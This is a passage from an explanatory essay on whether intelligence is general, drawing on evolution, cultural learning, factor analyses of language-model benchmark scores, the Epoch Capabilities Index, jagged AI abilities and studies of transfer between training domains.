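Multiplying the scores favours balanced minds, because a low score reduces the product, but the most specialised mind still scores highest overall. Armstrong also supposed that different kinds of intelligence might be hard to combine. Joining a social specialist to a spatial one might give scores of only 21, 21 and 5, whose product of 2,205 is lower than either specialist's alone.

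The result depends entirely on made-up figures for how much effort each mind takes to build. If the same effort could build a mind with scores of 15, 15 and 15, its power would be 3,375 and the generalist would be more powerful. Armstrong offered the example as a possibility, and he remained convinced that general intelligence was possible and the greatest cause for concern.

One commenter on the post noted that evolution had produced no animal specialised for chemical engineering or programming, and asked why people can learn either job if a general learner that later specialises is such a poor design. Armstrong replied that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot, and that human societies took a very long time to become as capable as they are now.

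The commenter's question shows that the case for specialists is incomplete, because somebody or something has to build each one. Natural selection needs many generations to produce an instinct, but a person can learn a trade in a few years. When the useful tasks keep changing, a quick learner may do better than a specialist whose task has disappeared.

A general learner can become a specialist, like the surgeon and the sailor in the earlier example. The supplement describes something similar in AI. A variant of the method behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, broke earlier records in chess, and the same algorithm could learn Atari video games. Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right that the best performer at any one task will be a specialist, a general learning process could have produced that specialist.

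### Evolved modules

Another objection to human generality is that the mind is a collection of many specialised mechanisms, or modules. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued this from the 1980s onwards, proposing that each module evolved to solve a problem our ancestors faced. They compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, which is useful in many situations because it contains many tools.

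Their theoretical argument is that a learner without specialised guidance could not have survived. Different problems have different standards of success, so rules for choosing good food don't help in choosing a good partner. Natural selection rewards having more surviving descendants, but our ancestors could not have learned how to achieve this by trial and error. They would have died long before they could compare how many grandchildren each possible way of living produced.

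Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to check this. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Usually fewer than a quarter get it right.

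People do much better when the rule concerns who may do what. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to check whether drinkers were old enough for beer. The logic was the same, but nearly three quarters chose correctly. Familiarity might explain the improvement, so in 1989 Cosmides tested invented rules, such as one that allowed only men with tattoos to eat cassava root. About three quarters of people still checked for cheats. She concluded that people have a module for catching those who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

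Other psychologists explained the results without such a module. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued in 1985 that people learn general rules about permission and apply them wherever they fit. Dan Sperber and colleagues showed in 1995 that people could also score well on rules unrelated to cheating if the puzzle was worded carefully. The puzzle does show that people reason better about some problems than about others with the same logical form. That is some evidence against the view that the mind is one all-purpose reasoner, but weaker evidence that evolution produced a separate mechanism for each kind of problem.

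Experiments on animals suggest that at least some parts of the brain are flexible. In 2000 Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported on ferrets whose visual nerves they had redirected at birth to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets learned to respond to light as something they saw, so that part of the brain could take on a new job, but their vision was less sharp than normal.

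Modules also can't easily explain reading. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for people to have evolved a module for it. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that readers reuse a part of the visual system that originally recognised objects and faces. Programmers presumably reuse older abilities too, since programming is even more recent than writing.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a way to reconcile the two views: what people call general intelligence might be a module for acquiring skills, which builds new specialised modules when a person practises. It would work well only when the brain could translate a new subject into something it already handles, such as shapes, movements or stories. This would explain why people can learn geometry in two or three dimensions but can hardly picture four. On this view, people are general learners because they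 can put specialised parts to new uses, but the range of those parts limits what they can learn.

### How much comes from culture?

The species comparison is between a chimpanzee and an adult from a modern society who has spent years learning from other people, so brains don't account for all of the difference. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that people succeed mainly because they learn from one another and accumulate knowledge over generations, and that they are not very impressive on their own.

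One of Henrich's examples is John Franklin's expedition to the Arctic, which left Britain in 1845. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. The sailors had the same kind of brains as the Inuit but didn't know how to build snow houses or hunt seals through the ice. The case is an imperfect test, because even skilled hunters might have struggled to feed so many men there.

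Bitter cassava illustrates why individual intelligence may not be enough. The root contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days before eating it. Someone who skipped a few steps would remove the bitter taste and might feel well for years while the poison slowly did harm. One person would find it very hard to work out which steps mattered, so copying the whole procedure is safer.

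In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested whether young children are better than apes at everything or mainly at learning from others. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze.

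The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tasks right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74%, while both kinds of ape scored between 33 and 36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for social learning. If children simply had more all-purpose intelligence, they should have done better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too.

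The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that the comparison favoured the children because the apes, unlike them, had to learn from and communicate with a member of another species. The test also measured what children could do at two and a half, not how much they could later learn. By the age of ten, the same children would have been far ahead of the chimpanzees at counting. Their lead might come from better teaching, a better ability to learn, or both.

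Giving chimpanzees a human upbringing helps to separate these explanations, because it shows that human culture does not produce human abilities without a brain that can absorb it. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes brought up a chimpanzee called Viki at home, but she learned to say only about four words. Chimpanzees lack the vocal control for speech, so in the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught another, Washoe, to use sign language. By their count she learned about 130 signs, but a typical child of three knows many more words and can combine them much more freely.

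A simple model shows how a modest difference between brains could produce a huge difference in what a species knows. Suppose that each generation remembers a fixed share of the techniques it inherits and invents one more. The number of techniques eventually settles at the point where inventions balance losses:

number of techniques = new techniques per generation ÷ share forgotten

If each generation adds one unit of knowledge and forgets half of what it inherits, the total settles at 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 units. If it forgets a tenth, the total is 10, and if it forgets a hundredth, the total is 100. A group that forgets a hundredth therefore knows 50 times as much as one that forgets half, although its members are no more inventive and remember only about twice as large a share. Doubling inventiveness would double each total.

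In this model, individual ability and culture multiply each other, so we can't divide a society's competence into a part that comes from each. But we can ask what would happen if only one of them changed, and human history gives a partial answer. People living 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, and one of their babies, if raised today, could probably learn physics. Most of what people have learned to do since then must therefore come from accumulated culture, not better brains.

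Vinding uses this history to criticise the chimpanzee analogy. The two great differences he identifies between humans and chimpanzees are symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. Both developed gradually among people, over thousands of years. He argues that neither advance can happen again, because a species can go from no science to some science only once. Later improvements may be large, but he expects them to be less fundamental.

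He also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. Because people can, Hanson says, they should be able to understand the general nature of much more capable minds. Hanson may be right, but understanding how a mind works doesn't make someone its equal. A programmer can know exactly how a chess engine chooses its moves and still lose every game to it. We also don't know that language and cumulative technology were the last leaps of their kind, and we may be no more able to identify a further one than apes were to identify language before it existed.

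Vinding's account of the past is more convincing than his prediction. A chimpanzee with a slightly better brain would not have built a rocket, and neither would a person who grew up alone. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who argues that people working together with computers and stores of knowledge already form greater-than-human intelligences. Armstrong similarly thought that societies and organisations come closer to general intelligence than any individual does. Nobody knows how to design a 747, mine the metal for it, train its pilots and run the airline all by themselves, but any healthy child could learn at least one of these jobs.

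## Do AI systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others?

Language models that score well on one test usually score well on others, and the pattern is stronger among them than among people. One general ability might explain this. But the scores could also rise together without any such ability, because newer and larger models are better at almost everything and companies train each new model on many subjects at once.

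### Strength and the football quotient

The blogger Scott Alexander compared intelligence with strength in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). If Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother, he can presumably lift more, grip harder, and beat her at boxing and wrestling. These advantages nearly always go together, so one word can cover them all. It is unclear whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, who might lift more but box worse. The word would be useless if arm strength were unrelated to grip strength.

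Alexander thinks "intelligence" is useful for the same reason. Einstein could beat a toddler at sums, riddles and reading, though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Beethoven. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, almost as strong as the 0.76 between the grip strengths of people's two hands. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3 on both parts. Alexander thinks this is because brains and neural networks get better at most kinds of thinking when they are larger and better organised and have more to learn from.

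A critic replied by imagining a "football quotient", which adds up a person's scores for dribbling, shooting and other skills. It would be a fairly good guide to who plays football well, and might even give some indication of who plays basketball well. If the test had a written part and a practical part, people's scores on the two would probably correlate, because people who play football learn the rules. But GPT-4 would have done very well on the written part and could not have kicked a ball, while a trained monkey might have done the opposite. The critic argued that human abilities correlate because nearly everyone has the same basic capacities, such as sight, long-term memory, language and control of their limbs. An AI system can lack any of these, so it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

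One commenter agreed that AI systems have no g factor apart from the amount of computation, but thought this was a huge exception. More computing power, more data and more efficient software have improved AI systems at almost everything, so they might play the part in AI that g plays in people. The commenter also expected missing equipment to matter less once language models could handle more than text. Developers have since given these models vision and the ability to use tools.

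The critic is clearly right about AI systems in general. On tests of chess, driving and predicting protein structures, Deep Blue, a self-driving car and AlphaFold would each do well on one and score zero on the other two. If each got full marks on its own test, the correlation between any two of the tests would be −0.5. But language models resemble one another in design and training, much as people resemble one another, so their scores could have a common factor even if the scores of AI systems as a whole do not.

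### How much one factor explains

Researchers usually report what share of the variance in test scores a single factor explains. Suppose many models take tests in mathematics, programming and history, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7. If we scale each test to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 3. The best single summary is the sum of the three scores. Its variance is 3 + 6 × 0.7 = 7.2, and dividing by 3 to return to the original scale gives 2.4. The summary therefore accounts for 2.4 ÷ 3 = 80% of the variance.

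Statisticians call this summary the first principal component. Factor analysis in the strict sense counts only the variance that tests share, and would give 70% here. The percentage also depends on the number of tests. With twelve tests and the same correlations, the first component would account for 72.5% of the variance, and with three uncorrelated tests it would still account for 33%. So we can't compare percentages from different studies directly.

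Combining small and large models can inflate the percentage of variance that the first component explains. Suppose small models average 30 points on each of the three tests and large models average 60. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the tests are uncorrelated, so small models that are good at mathematics are no more likely than other small models to be good at history. The first component explains 33% of the variance in either group. In a combined sample with equal numbers of small and large models, each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.69 and the first component explains 79%. Similarly, spelling scores would correlate with long-jump distances in a combined sample of six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds, because the older children would generally do better at both.

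The combined figure is correct, because large models are better at all three subjects. We can use it to predict how a larger model will perform, but not whether, if two models are equally large, the one that is better at mathematics will also be better at history.

### Factor analyses of language models

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the results of 421 versions of language models on twelve tests. The results came from a larger leaderboard of July 2026, from which Zhu left out tests and versions with too few scores. Some versions were the same model with different settings. Only 96 versions had results for every test. Among those 96, scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance.

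Four of the tests imitated paid professional work or required a model to use tools over many steps. Zhu tested whether these formed a factor of their own, as they might if office work required something that exams don't. They didn't, by the rule Zhu had chosen beforehand. But when Zhu hid each of these tests in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, a simple average explained about 77% of the variation and a summary with three factors explained about 81%. The gain is small, and some prediction methods reversed it, but it suggests an average leaves out a little about what each model is good at.

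Newer models also did better across the tests. Release date explained about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. After Zhu removed the effect of release date from each test, the factor's share of the variance common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this change is very uncertain, with a 95% range from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on each of five well-known tests. The first component explained 90% of the variance in those scores, or 77% after he removed the upward trend over time. The next component, which separated school arithmetic and short programming exercises from competition mathematics and graduate-level science, explained about 7%.

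Krakauer argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On a set of four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four later models, which are far too few to establish a trend. When he subtracted the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. That average is weak evidence of specialisation, because subtracting an overall score from five similar tests leaves remainders that roughly cancel out, which by itself produces an average of about −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

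Other analyses gave similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with signs of two further factors. Krakauer puts the usual figure for people at 40 to 60%.

Researchers disagree more about how many factors there are. Zhu notes that one earlier study found three factors among 29 models and another found eight among 60, partly because they used different rules for which factors to keep. The number also depends on the choice of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists needed decades of research to assemble tests covering most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI systems may need different ones.

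### Is the common factor just size?

Two studies of openly available models support the commenter who compared computation with g. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on six tests and settled on a description with one general factor and a separate factor for each test. The general factor rose strongly with the number of parameters, the values that a neural network learns. Most of the separate factors hardly changed with size, though the one for a broad test of knowledge changed more.

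Neither size nor training improved every ability equally. After Hardy and colleagues controlled for the general factor, models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on a test of following instructions and lower on a test of informal reasoning. Many of the models were modified copies of a few originals, so 4,000 models provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 people would.

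Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 19 reasoning tasks. Models' scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.64 on average, which fell to 0.48 when he used how far each model scored above or below what its size predicted. In a conventional analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and he concluded that it largely reflected model size.

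The size of that factor also depended on the statistical method. Kearns modeled scores as rising with ability along an S-shaped curve, which flattens near the bottom and top of the scale, instead of a straight line. He found two large factors, with roughly 41% and 37% of the shared variance. Including model size in the calculation barely changed this result, so the curve's shape seems to have split the dominant factor.

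Kearns separates model size from ability, which makes sense for working out what a particular test measures. But a factor that rises with size still matters for judging risk, because companies can build larger models. The remaining correlation of 0.48 also suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. Some models may have had better data or training methods, which would help with many tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

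A test stops being useful for comparing new models once they all get nearly full marks. Evaluators then switch to harder tests, so models released several years apart often have few tests in common. To compare such models, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index used 41 tests in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

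Examiners use a similar method to compare students who sat different exams. If Ann gets 70% on one exam and Bob gets 70% on another, we can't tell who did better. But if students who took both exams got lower marks on Bob's, his was probably harder, and his 70% is more impressive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score that a model should get on a test:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

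C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The table shows two tests with a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is what Chollet's test with coloured grids is now called.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
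|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty level well, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range of capability.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores and not a model's size or release date. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The November 2026 *Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published a few days later, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

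The formula gives every model a single capability value, however uneven its scores are. Suppose two tests have the same difficulty, slope and amount of random error. A model that scores 90% on one and 10% on the other would get about the same index as a model that scores 50% on both. A high index therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is good at everything.

A single number for each AI model predicts most of its test scores well, because models rank similarly on different tests. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different tests. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as programming, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Epoch warns that correlations tend to be higher between tests that include both very old and very new models, since almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025.

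People don't fit on this scale so easily. Most people do very well on certain abstract puzzles but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done the reverse. A single scale can't produce both rankings, so researchers who added human test-takers to a similar index in the summer of 2026 gave everyone four scores, roughly for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-and-answer tests. The best models ranked above every group of people in scientific knowledge but below human experts at abstract puzzles. These estimates were shaky because only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test had a result.

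### One ability, or many investments?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons that benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

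Test scores look much the same in both worlds, but the essay finds some evidence for the contingent one in the component that explains most of the variance after general capability. Models score highly on this component if they are good at operating computers over many steps but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this as a description of Anthropic's Claude models. The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest came from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer use, and its models didn't become equally outstanding at mathematics.

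This component was only borderline statistically significant, so Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, because a company wouldn't need separate data for every industry if improvement in one field carried over to all the others. But it might still buy the data even if much of the improvement carried over. Properly testing how much carries over would require training a model in one field and measuring the effect on others.

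In the contingent world, unlike the deep one, a company could probably make a model better at programming without also making it better at lying. In either world, models could still become broadly capable if developers keep paying to improve all their abilities.

A common factor also reflects only the kinds of ability tested. Most of these studies test mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and office work, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could win over a hostile committee or plan a military campaign.

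Safety tests show a different pattern. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzes 134 models on eight such tests and finds that a single factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly. Three factors fitted much better. One was how readily a model refuses requests, and another was truthfulness, which had almost no correlation with refusal.

Generality doesn't require a common factor behind different abilities. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) imagine engineers who want a robot that can play handball, badminton and polo. The engineers can measure how well it plays all three without assuming that it has "athletic intelligence". Dhar and colleagues recommend measuring AI systems the same way. They also found that users didn't always prefer the models with the best ARC-AGI scores.

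How people explain AI systems' test scores can affect which dangers they take seriously. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes "realist" researchers, who think intelligence is one universal capacity, from "pluralists", who think it is a collection of different ones. When larger models do better on many tests, realists see progress towards superintelligence, which they consider the main risk. Pluralists see improvements at particular tasks and expect different dangers in different fields.

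### Jagged abilities

Models' scores can share a strong common factor even when the models are much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. For example, a series of models might start 30 points above people at programming and 30 points below them at reading maps. If each new model gains five points at both, the two scores are perfectly correlated, but the models are still worse than people at reading maps until the sixth improvement brings them level. Researchers call such a profile jagged when the tasks a system does badly seem no harder than those it does well.

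ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard software, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard software, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

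The gap of almost 30 points between Astra's results came from the software around the model, so a low score can reflect a poor setup rather than a missing ability. Models with similar scores on a single index can also differ on a particular test. Astra and Fable 5.2 were roughly level on the Epoch index, but their standard results on this test were nearly nine points apart. And a weakness can disappear within months, especially once a well-known test has drawn attention to it.

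*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports large differences in how well AI agents do the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. It estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The overall success rate would therefore be a poor guide for a manager deciding which of these two jobs to give an agent. But these figures don't by themselves show that the agents' abilities are uneven by human standards, because writing the code may be harder for people too.

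### Scoring AI against an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a way to measure how far AI systems are from artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient at cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. As Krakauer notes, the definition draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew partly out of John B. Carroll's hierarchy of human abilities. The paper scores systems on ten broad abilities, each worth up to ten points, for a maximum score of 100.

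| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total was more than twice GPT-4's, but the gains were uneven. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, so it couldn't learn a job from experience as a new employee does. These scores no longer describe the best models, which are far ahead of GPT-5 on the Epoch index.

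Adding up the points treats the ten abilities as equally important and lets a high score in one make up for a low score in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90 could still have a kind of amnesia. If we multiplied the scores instead, as Stuart Armstrong did in his model of power, GPT-5 would get zero. Both methods seem too simple. A system that can't form memories can still be extremely useful, and it may be able to compensate by keeping notes.

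The choice of abilities also favours people. Psychologists built the theory by studying how people's abilities differ, and it leaves out abilities that no human has, such as reading a thousand books in an afternoon. A system could score below 100 under this definition and still do many things that no educated adult could do.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against ranking AI systems and people on a single scale. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", better than any person in some domains and worse than most people in others, with surprising mistakes even in the domains where it excels. Many other writers imagine AI progressing from narrow competence through human-level intelligence to superintelligence.

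Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that to give an AI system an overall score, someone would have to list every type of task, decide how much each one matters, measure performance on all of them and choose a formula for combining the results. Two schemes that were about equally reasonable could give the same system very different scores. Leike and Hutter's proofs show how far the choice of weights can change a score in theory, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the same problem affects any practical attempt.

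Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image-recognition programs as one example. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice no change, yet the program mislabels it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing, since no person would confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes with optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence. They conclude that a single absurd error or brilliant result is poor evidence of how capable a system is overall.

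Part of their argument is that a single scale loses a great deal of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". Among language models, the correlations are strong, so a single index is a good summary of the difference between GPT-4 and a model released three years later. It is less useful for choosing between two leading models from the same month, and least useful for comparing a model with a person.

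An AI system with uneven abilities would count as a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition only once it had overtaken people in nearly all of its weakest areas. By then, it might have been far better than any person at programming or biology for years.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it surpasses them may be caught off guard. She calls systems with both superhuman strengths and obvious deficits "savant systems". Such a system could break into a bank's computers better than any human expert and still be unable to follow the plot of a film.

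## Does training an AI system in one domain improve it in others?

Training a language model in one domain often improves it in related domains, but it can also make the model worse elsewhere. An AI system can also become competent in many domains in other ways. Developers can train it on every domain they care about, so that nothing has to carry over between them. The system may also learn a new task during use, from instructions or a few examples.

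Suppose a language model drafts good rental contracts. Training on code may have made it precise, its training data may have included thousands of contracts, or the user may have pasted three contracts into the prompt for it to copy. The drafts could look the same in each case, so researchers who want to know why the model drafts contracts well have to control both its training data and its prompt.

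### From Deep Blue to Gato

Deep Blue did not gain broad competence in any of these ways. IBM's engineers designed chips that examined about 200 million chess positions per second, and grandmasters helped choose its opening moves.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used a much more general method. It started with only the rules of a game and learned by playing against itself. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. The same method also worked for Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game, so the chess network couldn't play Go, and its training didn't help the Go network learn.

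DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single network that could play Atari video games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted words, images and movements into one kind of sequence and trained the network to predict what came next, mostly by imitating specialised systems. Gato achieved at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. It was broad because DeepMind had trained it on all 604. On tasks left out of training, Gato needed demonstrations and further training. Its earlier training helped with some of these but not with the Atari game Boxing, perhaps because the game's images looked so unlike those from the other tasks.

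Today's language models take broad training much further, because they learn to predict the next word in text on almost every subject. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe how a model's prediction error falls steadily as developers add computing power. With an exponent of −0.1, within the range they report, ten times as much computing power cuts the error by about a fifth. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that nobody can say in advance which abilities will appear as the error falls. A model's average error might drop because it has become much better at predicting legal documents, even if it has hardly improved on recipes.

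### Practising only mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer by training copies of Qwen3-14B, a language model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned to reproduce worked solutions written by a larger model (supervised fine-tuning). Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward whenever the final answer was right (reinforcement learning).

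The table shows the average scores, in per cent, on four tests of each kind. The other reasoning tests covered science, programming, medicine and planning. The tests that need little reasoning included following instructions and answering questions about a short passage.

| Kind of test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
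| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The copy trained by imitation and the copy trained by reinforcement learning both became much better at mathematics, but imitation more than halved the model's average score on the tests that need little reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score in all three groups of tests.

Most of the gain in other reasoning came from the planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7% and both trained copies scored over 65%. On the remaining three tests, reinforcement learning raised the average from 36.6% to 46.2%, while imitation raised it only to 37.5%. The programming score fell from 29.7% to 21.9% after imitation.

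Some of these changes are probably in how the model words its answers rather than in what it can work out. The original model answered only 10% of the questions about a short passage correctly, and the copy trained by imitation answered 1.7% correctly. A model of this size can usually answer such questions, so it may have been giving answers in a form the test didn't accept.

Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models by dividing each one's average percentage gain on other tests by its gain in mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher ratios, whatever their size or design. However, a lower ratio doesn't always mean a greater loss of ability. Another copy of Qwen3-14B, trained to imitate solutions without lengthy reasoning, had a ratio of −250% on tests that need little reasoning, compared with −41% for the copy in the table. It had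 lost less ability, averaging 29.0 instead of 21.1, but its ratio was worse because it had gained so little in mathematics.

The training methods may have different effects because a model trained by imitation has to match another model's solution word by word, so it picks up that model's way of writing along with its mathematics. Reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful solutions more likely. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly changed the model's use of logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation changed many words unrelated to the task.

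They also measured how far training shifted activity inside the network. On mathematics problems, imitation shifted it more than twice as far as reinforcement learning did (19.2 against 8.5 on their scale). But on tests that need little reasoning, where the scores differed most, the shifts were almost equal (38.2 and 36.9). The size of the shift therefore can't fully explain the difference in scores.

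### Which domains help one another

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an older Alibaba model, on one domain at a time and tested them on six: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, which includes predicting a program's output without running it. They used only reinforcement learning, with 3,000 problems per domain.

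The model readily improved at mathematics, programming and science when it was trained on other domains, but it improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly when it was trained on those particular problems. Even in mathematics and programming, training on other domains helped much more with easy tests than with hard ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any training in reasoning helped it use what it had learned.

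If so, an improvement in mathematics after practice in programming doesn't mean that programming taught the model mathematics. One way to check is to let the model try each problem many times. On competition mathematics, the smaller original model caught up with its trained version when both had 64 attempts, so training had mostly helped it find answers it could already produce in fewer attempts. The larger trained model stayed ahead of its original version. On zebra puzzles, which involve using a list of clues to work out who lives in which house, training extended what both models could solve.

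Other researchers have found that Qwen models improve at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, while other model families benefit much less. Huan et al. and Cheng et al. both used Qwen, so their results may not apply equally to other models.

A small model that another team had trained on mathematics scored 87% on one mathematics test but under 1% on zebra puzzles. A model of the same size trained on all six domains scored 77% on the mathematics test and 39% on the puzzles. The puzzles give partial credit, so even guesses should score more than 1%, which suggests the mathematics model may have failed to put its answers in the required form. Some of the other model's advantage on the puzzles may therefore come from learning that form rather than from learning logic.

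Training on harder problems can also reduce transfer. When Cheng and colleagues gave the small model mostly difficult mathematics problems instead of a mixture, its score on a competition test rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a set of short programming exercises fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

Training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Goldfeder and colleagues had warned that tasks can compete for a network's capacity, but these six domains hardly competed. The mixture contained as many problems from each domain as that domain's separate training set, plus 15,000 from the others, so the model had more training overall. A developer who wants a broad model therefore has good reason to train on every domain, for example by adding logic puzzles instead of relying on transfer from mathematics to logic.

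### Transfer from code and pictures

Training language models on code from an early stage also seems to improve them at other tasks. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the company Cohere compared small language models trained on text alone with models trained on text and code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2%, and made the models about 12 times better at programming. As in people, training improved the practised skill far more than distant ones.

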